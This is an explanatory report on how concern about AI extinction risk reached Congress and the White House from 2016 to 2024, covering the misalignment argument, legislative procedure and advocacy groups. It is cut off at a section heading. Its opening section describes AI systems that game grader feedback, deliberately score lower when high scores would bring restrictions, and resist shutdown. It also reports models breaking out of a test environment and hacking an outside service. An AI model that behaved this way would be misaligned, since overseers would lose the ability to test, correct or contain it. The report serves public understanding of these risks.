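# AI Existential Risk in Washington: How the Issue Reached Policymakers and Who Brought It There

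## What is the concern, and how does Washington take up an issue?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. For decades, mostly computer scientists and philosophers discussed the idea. Members of Congress and federal officials now discuss it too, and Washington has a community of groups, funders, staff and volunteers who work mainly on catastrophic or existential risk from AI (the "risk-focused community"). To follow their work, a newcomer needs to understand the argument that worries them and roughly how Congress handles an issue.

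### The argument for existential risk

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. The argument starts from the premise that companies will build AGI and eventually superintelligence.

Engineers train a modern AI system on enormous numbers of examples and tasks, rather than writing out its behavior line by line. An algorithm adjusts the system's internal connections toward whatever scores well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the research with advisers from more than 30 countries, describes how this can leave a system with goals its developers never intended, which is called misalignment. Sometimes the score is a poor measure of what the trainers wanted. In one experiment, feedback on answers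 made AI systems better at convincing human graders that their answers were correct, but did not make the answers correct more often. Sometimes a system learns the wrong thing from its training. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

Testing should catch such faults, but models now regularly recognize when they are being tested. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions on their use.

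The last step is loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system. A system cannot reach its goal if it is switched off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to avoid shutdown. If it is also better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking, it may succeed, and humanity's survival would then depend on aims that nobody chose. The argument does not depend on the system being malicious or conscious, though popular versions often add traits like these. *How AI Could Kill Us All*, Klare's (2026) article in *The Nation*, describes superintelligence as having "its own aspirations and preferences." Bengio and colleagues instead define the dangerous abilities purely by a system's observable behavior.

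Experts disagree widely about how likely any of this is. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI systems would need three things at once: abilities strong enough to undermine human control, a tendency to use them that way, and a deployment that gave them the opportunity, such as access to cloud computing or the power grid. Some experts think AI will never develop these abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. Others consider extinction plausible enough to prepare for now.

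Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence up to December 2025, that existing systems could not cause a loss of control. That judgment is now dated, because in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. This was far short of escaping human control permanently, but evading oversight is one of the abilities Bengio and colleagues list, and these models did it outside the laboratory.

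### Three other worries that travel with it

Policymakers in Washington usually discuss loss of control alongside misuse, present-day harms and the rivalry with China. These four concerns lead them toward different policies.

Misuse means that a person does harm with an AI system that works as its user wishes. Making AI perfectly obedient would therefore solve the problem of lost control but would not prevent misuse. Biological weapons are the usual example. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon.

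Present-day harms include biased decisions, scams, fake intimate images and lost jobs. The evidence for them comes from events that have already happened, though it is uneven. Bengio and colleagues found no effect of AI on overall employment in early studies, but some signs of falling demand for junior workers in exposed occupations such as writing. People who work on bias and people who work on extinction often have different fields and funders, and each group sometimes suspects the other of distracting from the real problem.

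People who fear losing a race to China worry about who builds the most powerful AI, and only indirectly about whether anyone can control it. Their natural response is to develop AI faster. People worried about loss of control see speed as part of the danger, because competition pressures developers to spend less on safeguards. The two groups can still agree on some measures, above all on keeping advanced models out of the hands of foreign spies.

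A single text often contains several of these worries. Klare's article opens with headlines about AI models that "went rogue" and others about AI and biological weapons, as if they reported one phenomenon. Legislation also combines worries, with better reason, because a provision that answers several fears can attract more votes. The defense policy act for fiscal year 2026 orders the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI, including AGI. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the committee must write a policy for reducing the risks of such systems and assess how far America's adversaries have come in pursuing them. The same law, as the legal publication Lawfare noted, directs the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. Because members of Congress could support the law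 for any of these reasons, a vote for it is almost no evidence about whether a member believes AI could kill everyone.

### How an issue moves through Congress

Members of Congress have little time, so a new subject usually reaches a staffer first. The staffer, who works for a member or a committee, typically reads the memo, takes the meeting and decides whether the boss should hear more.

If the member wants to act, staff start drafting. They may circulate a discussion draft, a text that nobody has formally introduced, to find out who objects. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft. According to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the draft would require the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and undergo audits twice a year. It would also block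 for three years state laws on the development of AI models. Lawyers call it preemption when a federal law overrides state laws. The "moratorium" on state AI laws that Congress has repeatedly fought over is one form of preemption.

Only a member of Congress can introduce a bill. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), a guide from Congress's research arm, describes what happens next. Each committee has jurisdiction over certain subjects, and the bill goes to the committee or committees whose subjects it touches. Committees receive far more bills than they can consider, so the chair, who always comes from the majority party, picks the few that get attention.

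One form of attention is a hearing, where invited witnesses testify and answer questions. Hearings inform members and bring a subject to the notice of their colleagues and the press. A bill moves forward at a markup, a meeting where committee members vote on amendments and then on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. In August 2026, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pressing for a markup of an AI bill called the FRONTIER Act and for new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). He had to press because Republicans held the House and therefore chaired every committee.

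Most bills never leave committee. Those that do still need time on the floor, which majority leaders control in the House. In the Senate, opponents can prolong debate until 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. Both chambers must pass identical text. The president can then veto the bill, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Bills that Congress has not passed by the end of its two-year term expire, and their sponsors have to start again.

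Introducing a bill is therefore a much smaller achievement than it sounds. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, which would require the biggest AI companies to build a way to quickly disable their systems. The House numbers its bills in order of introduction, so members had already introduced nearly ten thousand others in less than two years.

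Very few AI bills have become law on their own. In June 2025 the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recorded no federal law giving any agency broad power over the development or use of AI. *Federal AI Legislative Tracker August 2026* (2026), a selective list by the law firm Steptoe, shows one enacted measure, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

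### The must-pass route

Members of Congress can get around the queue by adding a provision to a must-pass bill, one that Congress feels obliged to enact every year. The best known is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets policy for the military. A provision inside it needs no floor vote of its own. Members who would never have voted for the provision separately accept it for the sake of the rest of the bill, and a president is unlikely to veto the whole bill over one section. Basumallik and colleagues counted nearly two dozen AI provisions in the version for fiscal year 2026.

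The Pentagon's committee on advanced AI began with *S. 2604* (2025), a short bill that Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced in July 2025. It ordered the secretary of defense to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" by April 1, 2026. Because the bill gave orders to the Pentagon, it went to the Armed Services Committee, which also writes the Senate's version of the NDAA. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reports that in December, House and Senate negotiators put a very similar committee into their compromise text, with the same deadline but a new name, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The provision became law on December 18, 2025, less than five months after Rounds introduced his bill, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures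 Steering Committee")* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

The law gave the committee no budget or staff of its own, and at the end of June 2026 Basumallik and colleagues could find no public sign that the Pentagon had set it up. In such cases members of Congress turn to oversight, often by letter. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had written to the secretary of defense in March asking for a briefing on the plans within 60 days, with an emphasis on competition with China. Such a letter has no legal force, but it lets officials know that a member is watching and puts a position on record. Advocates value letters and hearings partly because they put positions on record, which advocates describe as moving the Overton window, the range of positions that people in politics can voice without losing standing.

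### Who may do what

Outside groups that want to influence policy face different rules depending on their legal form. Most think tanks, which publish research and brief officials, are 501(c)(3) organizations, named after a section of the tax code. Donors can deduct gifts to these groups from their taxable income. In return, the groups must stay out of election campaigns entirely, and lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of what they do.

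Because "substantial" is vague, some groups choose a fixed formula instead. Under the formula in the IRS guide *Measuring lobbying activity*, a charity that spends $2 million a year may spend up to $250,000 of it on lobbying. The allowance rises with the group's budget until it reaches a maximum of $1 million at a budget of $17 million. Only a quarter of the allowance may go to appeals that urge the public to contact legislators.

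Much of what a layperson would call lobbying falls outside these limits. The exceptions listed in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung 2024) include nonpartisan research, testimony that a committee has officially requested, and discussion of broad social issues that doesn't address specific legislation. A think tank researcher can generally explain to a Senate office how an AI system might escape control without this counting as lobbying, but asking the office to support a particular bill is lobbying. A public appeal for a general policy can also count as lobbying, even when it names no bill.

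A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organization, has far more freedom. According to the IRS, lobbying can be its only activity. It may also campaign in elections, as long as that is not its main work. Its donors get no charitable deduction. Neither kind of group generally has to name its donors publicly, which makes it hard to trace who pays for advocacy on any side of the AI debate.

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums to influence elections, as long as it does not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Super PACs date from 2010, when two court rulings led the Federal Election Commission, in *AO 2010-11* (2010), to let one such committee take unlimited money from people, companies and unions. Unlike the nonprofits, super PACs must disclose their donors, but a donor may be a nonprofit that keeps its own backers private.

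Lobbyists register under a separate law. An employee counts as a lobbyist only after more than one contact with officials. Lobbying must also take up at least 20 percent of the employee's working time for the organization over three months, according to Inside Political Law's *LDA's Registration Thresholds Increase for Lobbyist Employers and Lobbying Firms* (2025). An organization with its own lobbyists need not register if it spends $16,000 or less on lobbying in a quarter, according to the Clerk of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Notices and Announcements*. Registered groups file public reports every quarter, but these omit a good deal, since a small group or a researcher who visits Congress occasionally may never appear in them.

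### The kinds of organization

The risk-focused community has at least one organization of nearly every type. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Coefficient's money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Many of the community's early donors and staff came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort.

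Some of that money pays for policy fellowships, which are fixed-term posts in a congressional office, agency or think tank. An outside body often pays the fellow's salary. The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs the best-known program. Research organizations working on the issue include RAND, which has advised the Pentagon since the 1940s; Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which studies technology and national security; and the Institute for Law & AI, which works on legal questions and where Basumallik and colleagues published their study of the NDAA. RAND and CSET also work on many subjects other than existential risk.

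Advocacy groups ask policymakers for specific things. ControlAI briefs legislators explicitly on extinction risk, the Center for AI Policy lobbied for safety legislation, and the Future of Life Institute campaigns both in public and in Congress. Americans for Responsible Innovation works on a wider set of AI issues, and its staff follow bills line by line. In *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, the group took credit for helping a section on assessing the Pentagon's AI models survive the final House–Senate negotiations. Advocates' accounts of their own success are hard to check because the negotiators do most of their bargaining in private, and every group that asked for a provision can claim credit for it afterward.

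## How did AI extinction risk first reach Washington?

The White House discussed extinction by AI in an official report in October 2016, six years before ChatGPT made advanced AI widely known. Over those six years, Congress held hearings on AI, created a national commission to study it and passed a law on catastrophic risks of every kind. Officials and lawmakers focused mostly on jobs, national security and competition with China. When extinction came up, it usually got only a few minutes of discussion or a few paragraphs of text.

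### The White House report of 2016

In May 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy announced a series of workshops on AI, including one on safety and control. It also asked the public for comments and received 161 responses. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that studied how to keep superintelligent AI under control, published excerpts from several in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). One of MIRI's researchers had submitted a response, as had the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* had brought the subject to a wide audience. Bostrom proposed four research topics, including how to stop an AI system from having an incentive to resist human interference.

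Other respondents wanted officials to leave the subject alone. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote that people who feared rogue AI misunderstood the technology. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, asked officials not to discuss AI in alarming terms when the risk was "entirely speculative." The AAAI, a professional society of AI researchers, reported that most people in the field were skeptical of superintelligence. But it also called for a new discipline of AI safety engineering and suggested that government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could keep control.

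This process produced the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, described how AI systems might design successively better ones until machines far exceeded human intelligence. In the worst version, people would be "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst." But the council concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy."

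It forecast that AGI was at least decades away and said private-sector experts agreed, although a footnote gave the range of expert opinion as 2030 to centuries from now. It also argued that the right policies for the near and medium term were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. It recommended that government tackle existing problems of privacy, security and safety, and fund research on longer-term ones. This argument depends on the forecast. If superintelligence were close, a government might want to restrict its development, but only if it took the danger seriously.

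The council did consider how officials might notice that AGI was arriving early. It had asked researchers which milestones would be a warning, and it suggested surveying experts repeatedly. President Obama similarly told *Wired* that autumn that it was prudent to think about benchmarks for general intelligence, but he said he had told his national security team to worry more about nearer threats.

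People who worried about superintelligence disagreed about whether this was good news. MIRI called the result "very promising" because the White House had acknowledged the risk and recommended long-term research. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, the computer scientist Hibbard (2016) suspected that officials had knowingly understated how much AI would change the world, to avoid alarming the public.

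### A senator asks about Skynet

On November 30, 2016, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence," the first congressional hearing devoted entirely to AI, according to his office's *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*. His opening statement was about economic growth and what would happen if the United States lost its lead to China or Russia.

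Later in the hearing, Cruz himself mentioned Skynet, the computer network that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films, according to the Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”* (2016). He asked whether Elon Musk was right to fear that AI developers were "summoning the demon." The witnesses agreed that there was no imminent threat. Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, called existing systems "idiot savants" that could handle only very specific kinds of data. But the witnesses also agreed that it was time to start thinking about the dangers.

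Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, did not mention extinction or loss of control in his written testimony, *Statement of Greg Brockman*. He might have been expected to, since OpenAI was then a nonprofit with a mission to build safe, advanced AI, and Musk was one of its two chairs. Brockman asked for more money for basic research, public contests to measure progress, and government forecasts of what AI would be able to do. He also wanted developers to work on safety early, because the designers of the internet had treated security as an afterthought and this was still causing problems.

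Another witness, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, devoted one sentence of his written testimony to the fear that AI systems might modify themselves, listing it among several safety problems that called for research. He had told the BBC the year before that he did not expect people to lose control of AI, according to Gizmodo's *Ted Cruz, Notable Human Man, Launches Investigation Into Artificial Intelligence*. Senator Bill Nelson, a Florida Democrat, also cited Musk at the hearing, but about job loss. He wanted to know what would happen to people whose whole occupation disappeared, the news site Inverse reported.

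Brockman was much more direct when he testified to two House science subcommittees in June 2018. According to the House transcript, he said the computing power behind the largest AI training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012. He said nobody knew whether this would be enough to produce AGI, but "we can't confidently rule it out." He said the core danger of AGI was rapid change, and one of his three examples was "machines pursuing goals that are mis-specified by their operator." This is misalignment, the first step in the argument for loss of control, but Brockman did not go on to discuss extinction.

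Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, disagreed with Brockman about timing. Persons thought AGI unlikely for decades, if it came at all. Representative Marc Veasey, a Texas Democrat, then asked how much Congress should worry about the "doomsday-like" predictions. Brockman answered that malicious users, unsafe design and badly chosen values were all real risks. Persons warned against letting science fiction drive the discussion. When Representative Randy Weber, a Texas Republican, asked whether losing dominance in AI would badly damage American competitiveness, all three witnesses said yes.

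### Musk's warning to the governors

Between those two hearings, Musk gave American politicians their bluntest public warning yet on the subject. He told a National Governors Association meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, on July 15, 2017, that AI was "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization," according to the transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*.

Musk also said regulators had to be able to make every AI company pause until they were satisfied that it was safe to go on. Governments usually regulate an industry only after years of accidents and public anger, he said, and with AI that would be too late. Companies could not slow down on their own because a competitor would crush them. He compared the oversight he wanted to the Federal Aviation Administration, which few passengers would want to abolish. When Governor Doug Ducey of Arizona asked what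 governors should do, Musk replied that the first job was to find out what was happening in the field, The Nevada Independent reported.

KPBS's *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a story from NPR, reports the governors' reactions. Ducey, a Republican who had spent his time in office cutting regulations, objected to writing rules before anyone knew what they were for. John Hickenlooper, Colorado's Democratic governor and later a US senator, said he had thought about Musk's remarks more than anything else at the meeting. Musk had warned about the survival of civilization, but when Hickenlooper described the threat to the public, he talked about weapons and something close to a cyberattack, which could cut off a city's electricity or water.

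Leading figures in the industry disagreed with Musk. Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, criticized the warning, according to Fortune (2017). Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, told NPR that the desire to dominate comes from testosterone rather than intelligence, so AI systems would not have it. His argument is a good answer to the *Terminator* version of the worry but a weaker one to the argument about avoiding shutdown, which doesn't require a desire to dominate.

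### The national-security route

Congress made its first large commitment to AI policy in the annual defense act of August 2018, which created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the 15-member commission. Congress told it to study how the United States could keep its technological advantage and the risks of military AI, including the danger that AI might escalate a conflict.

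In its final report, published in March 2021, the commission mainly warned that the United States could lose its lead in AI to China. On safety, it focused on whether soldiers and officials could rely on AI systems and on how automated weapons might turn a crisis into a war. It recommended that the government publicly affirm that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. This recommendation concerned human control of nuclear weapons, not of a superintelligence, and the commission did not base its case on human extinction.

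One of the commissioners, Jason Matheny, was meanwhile setting up a think tank. He had run IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended a grant of $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, and further grants followed in 2021. CSET opened as the largest AI policy center in the country, according to Georgetown, with offices planned near the Capitol. Matheny's founding team included a former CIA analyst of Chinese technology, a former Pentagon cyber official and a former chief judge of the military's highest court. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, had advised policymakers on AI at Open Philanthropy.

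Open Philanthropy explained why it funded the center in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019). It argued that national security officials often cared too much about having better technology than other countries. Superior technology does not prevent accidents, arms races, or crises in which each side feels it must strike first or lose its weapons. Open Philanthropy thought that a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make those dangers much worse, and it hoped that well-advised officials would take them more seriously. It did not mention extinction, and its reference to accidents at most implied loss of control.

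The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 did address extinction, but AI was not its focus. Senator Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, introduced the bill that June with Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat who had been the senior Democrat at Cruz's hearing in 2016. It became law in December as part of the must-pass annual defense act. The act defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. It orders the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess such risks over the following 30 years, and to plan for protecting civilians in a catastrophe. The dangers it names include pandemics, nuclear war and asteroid impacts. It covers AI through a general reference to threats from emerging technologies, so a member could easily have voted for it without having thought about superintelligence.

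### Did advocates choose security language on purpose?

People who feared extinction may have deliberately talked about national security instead, because Washington would listen to that. The founding of CSET is the best test of this, because its funder and director both explained their reasons publicly at the time.

Open Philanthropy deliberately chose security officials as its audience. It filed the grant under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" and wanted to change how those officials thought about those risks. It had checked Matheny's reputation with defense and intelligence leaders, and it valued his standing with them. It had also paid for outreach about *Technology Roulette*, a report in which former Navy secretary Richard Danzig similarly argued that technological superiority is not the same as security.

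Matheny had also made his own interest in extinction public in a 2007 paper called *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*. But he did not raise the subject in Georgetown University's *Q&A With Jason Matheny*, an interview for CSET's launch. He said that existing systems were not going to lead to Skynet, and that people should worry about how easily those systems broke. By contrast, Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, recommended CSET to donors in a report on safeguarding the long-term future, according to EA Forum's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*.

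None of this shows that security was a disguise. Open Philanthropy published its reasons where any official or journalist could read them. It expected CSET to "communicate carefully" because it worried that drawing attention to AI and security might lead to premature regulation, which it thought could do harm. Out of context, the phrase can look like an instruction to avoid frightening topics. Open Philanthropy also described arms races and accidents as important dangers in their own right. Some people who worried about superintelligence spoke openly about it. MIRI and Bostrom wrote to the White House about it in 2016, and Brockman told Congress about misaligned AGI in 2018.

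Public grant pages and interviews support the claim that the people behind CSET deliberately approached Washington through national security and were cautious about causing alarm. These sources can't settle whether the group privately agreed to avoid the word "extinction."

The approach also carried a risk, which Open Philanthropy could foresee, that officials who learned about AI from security experts would conclude that the United States had to build it faster. When Georgetown's interviewer asked Matheny what policymakers were struggling with, his first example was how the United States compared with other countries in AI capabilities, workforce, data and hardware.

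## Why did attention surge in 2023 and fall back in 2024?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, six years after Cruz's hearing. A year later, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, asked a group of experts to estimate the chance that AI would end in catastrophe. By May 2024, Schumer and three colleagues had published a plan for AI legislation that put off most questions of regulation. By then, one of the House members most worried about AI was asking what exactly Congress should prevent.

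Earlier warnings had concerned machines that did not exist, but members of Congress and their staff could try ChatGPT at their desks. It could hold a conversation, write poems and computer programs, and pass many standardized tests. It did not threaten anyone's survival, but it made AGI seem closer. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell (2023) told senators in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* that every AI researcher he had talked to in the past year had come to expect AGI sooner.

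### Ten weeks in spring 2023

On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released a stronger model called GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree quickly. It also called for a new regulator, tracking of the largest computing clusters, and liability for harm caused by AI. Elon Musk, Russell and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio signed, as did more than 30,000 other people. They may not all have had the same fear, since the letter raises propaganda and lost jobs before "loss of control of our civilization."

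The White House did not take the most extreme warnings about AI seriously. On March 30, a Fox News reporter asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, that the most likely result of building superhuman AI was that "literally everyone on Earth will die." Jean-Pierre laughed and complimented the reporter on his delivery, according to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*. Within weeks, though, the White House had called in the heads of technology companies to press them on safety, and the economist Samuel Hammond had written in Politico Magazine that worries about AI had "suddenly seized Washington."

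Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16. Its chair, Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a recording in which AI imitated his voice, according to Akin Gump's *Senate Judiciary OpenAI Hearing* (2023). Altman asked Congress to regulate his industry. He wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, as GeekWire reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023), and he supported a new agency to license powerful systems. Senators from both parties discussed the merits of a national AI regulator.

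Another witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, disagreed with him. She asked for "precision regulation," according to PBS's *Watch live*, by which IBM meant rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) shows that Blumenthal reminded Altman that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but then suggested that Altman may have had jobs in mind. In 2017, Hickenlooper had similarly turned Musk's warning into a worry about cyberattacks.

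Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, which warns of extinction by AI rather than job losses. Its single sentence calls for the world to treat that risk as "a global priority," on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Representative Ted Lieu and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who had given the fear of self-modifying AI one sentence in his 2016 testimony. No leader of Meta had signed at the launch, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

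The statement made the subject respectable. A staffer who raised extinction with a skeptical boss could now point out that people building the technology had signed it. But it contained no policy, so a company could sign without accepting any specific rule. In July the same Judiciary subcommittee heard Bengio, Russell and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and spent far more time on catastrophic risk than it had at Altman's hearing.

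### Schumer's closed forums

Schumer thought ordinary committee hearings were too slow and shallow for AI, so he held nine private "AI Insight Forums" with Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young between September 13 and December 6, 2023. Participants spoke without cameras while senators and staff listened and took notes. Miller's (2023) *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* records who came and what they discussed.

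The first forum brought in the chief executives of more than a dozen companies. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that, by Schumer's account, everyone raised a hand when he asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI. This was a weak commitment, because a raised hand could mean support for Altman's licensing agency or for IBM's much narrower rules. The risk-focused community was also represented at the October forum on innovation, where Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, presented five recommendations in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* (2023).

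The eighth forum, on the morning of December 6, was titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios." Seventeen people took part. Bengio, Russell and Malo Bourgon, the chief executive of MIRI, considered extinction a serious possibility. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor, Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, were skeptics. Other participants came from OpenAI, Anthropic, the AFL-CIO union federation, a biosecurity firm and a robot maker. Guests and staffers filled the room, but besides the four hosts, Miller lists only two senators who attended any of it.

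In his *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), Schumer asked for a concrete, sober discussion that would not cause panic. He then gave each participant thirty seconds to state a "p(hope)" and a "p(doom)," AI researchers' slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Bourgon's estimate was in the double digits. Omaar considered the risk comparable to other unproven dangers, such as physicists accidentally creating a black hole. Russell objected to forecasting doom like the weather, when people could still decide what happened. Several participants answered zero, and Russell told Miller that these were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in the matter.

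### What the participants submitted

Schumer's office published written statements from 15 of the 17, listed in *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. In the bleakest, *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) wrote that human extinction was the most likely result if companies built smarter-than-human AI before anyone had solved alignment. He wanted an office with the power to license the most advanced development, a registry of advanced AI chips, and an international coalition whose members would refuse to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed it was safe.

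Bengio and Russell both wanted to put the burden of proof on developers. *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) compares a powerful AI system to a new drug, which regulators treat as unsafe until its maker shows otherwise. Bengio wanted developers to make their case before they finished training the system and the regulator to have an off-switch. Russell proposed "red lines" that would require a system to come off the market at once if, for instance, it copied itself or broke into other computers.

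Casado thought the talk of doom was itself dangerous. *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023) warned that licensing would help big companies shut out startups and would give China a chance to overtake the United States. He also claimed that the AI industry had "solved" the problem of explaining how its models reach their conclusions. Bourgon and Russell correctly told the senators the same day that it had not.

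In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), Ng estimated the risk of extinction by AI by breaking it into three steps. A leading system would have to adopt a goal that involved wiping out humanity (under 0.1 percent), other AI systems would have to fail to stop it (under 1 percent), and it would have to gain the means to kill everyone (under 1 percent). Multiplying these figures gives one chance in ten million over a century. Ng offered this as an illustration of method and admitted that his assumptions were debatable. The steps are also linked, because a system able to hide its goals from its developers would have a better chance of getting past other systems and reaching weapons. The second and third figures should therefore rise once the first step has happened.

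Ng and Bourgon did agree on one request. Both wanted more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that sets technical standards, to study what dangerous things AI systems could do. Ng expected the work to show that most of the fears were unrealistic.

### What the senators said afterwards

Schumer ended the session with points he thought everyone could agree on. According to his *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), one was that alignment research was key to "decreasing existential risk from AI systems" and that the federal government should help it happen quickly. Another was that competition from open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, could improve safety. There was less agreement on this second point than Schumer suggested. Casado and Ng had argued for open source, but Bengio had warned that releasing the most capable models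 this way could be catastrophic.

Schumer told reporters that the panelists had been calmer than the public debate. Young, an Indiana Republican, said there were "many gradations" between doomsday and no doomsday, and he wanted a vocabulary and method for measuring them, according to the Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence*. Rounds said it was now up to the committees to decide what interested them, which returned the issue to the slow process Schumer had tried to avoid.

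### The retreat of 2024

Industry and policymakers hoped the forums would lay the groundwork for laws in 2024, according to Axios' *Senate AI forums wrap for 2023 this week* (2023). In March 2024, Young discussed the forums with Casado at an event held by Casado's firm. Young said in Casado's (2024) *Why America Must Lead in AI Investment with Senator Todd Young* that his colleagues had left the forums convinced that regulation should have a "light touch," and that the forums had restrained some who might have regulated aggressively. Casado asked for his p(doom). "Low, but not non-existent," Young replied. He said it was necessary to hedge against such dangers, starting with much more study before the government took costlier steps. Young was speaking to investors, but his answer was close to what he had told reporters in December.

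The four hosts published their plan on May 15. Lazzaro (2024) wrote in *Senate AI group punts on regulation* that the senators had "punted" on regulation while urging the government to spend billions on AI. The Center for AI Policy, which wanted binding safety rules, complained in *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024) that "the roadmap has no destination."

That spring Politico described a loosely coordinated lobbying campaign, led by IBM and Meta, against strict rules for advanced AI. The chipmaker Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz, smaller AI startups and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch also took part. They argued that AI was mainly a business opportunity and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China. Politico reported that the campaign had already led key lawmakers to tone down their warnings.

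Lieu was one of its two main examples. In 2023 he said he was "freaked out" by the most advanced AI systems and called for regulation. A year later he was co-chair of the House task force on AI and unconvinced that Congress had to crack down. "Okay, maybe we should be scared," he told Politico, but he would need to know "the threat or the harm that we're trying to stop" before writing a law.

Jay Obernolte, the task force's Republican chair, went further. After months of conversations with IBM and its allies, according to Politico, he said more lawmakers now doubted whether advanced models were so dangerous. He called licensing "the wrong path." He said his colleagues had become "much more realistic" and understood that AI's possible harms did not include "an army of evil robots." But Russell had told the Senate in December that an AI system did not need a body to do enormous damage, since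 it could already send email, buy goods online and hire people.

### The Center for AI Safety comes to Washington

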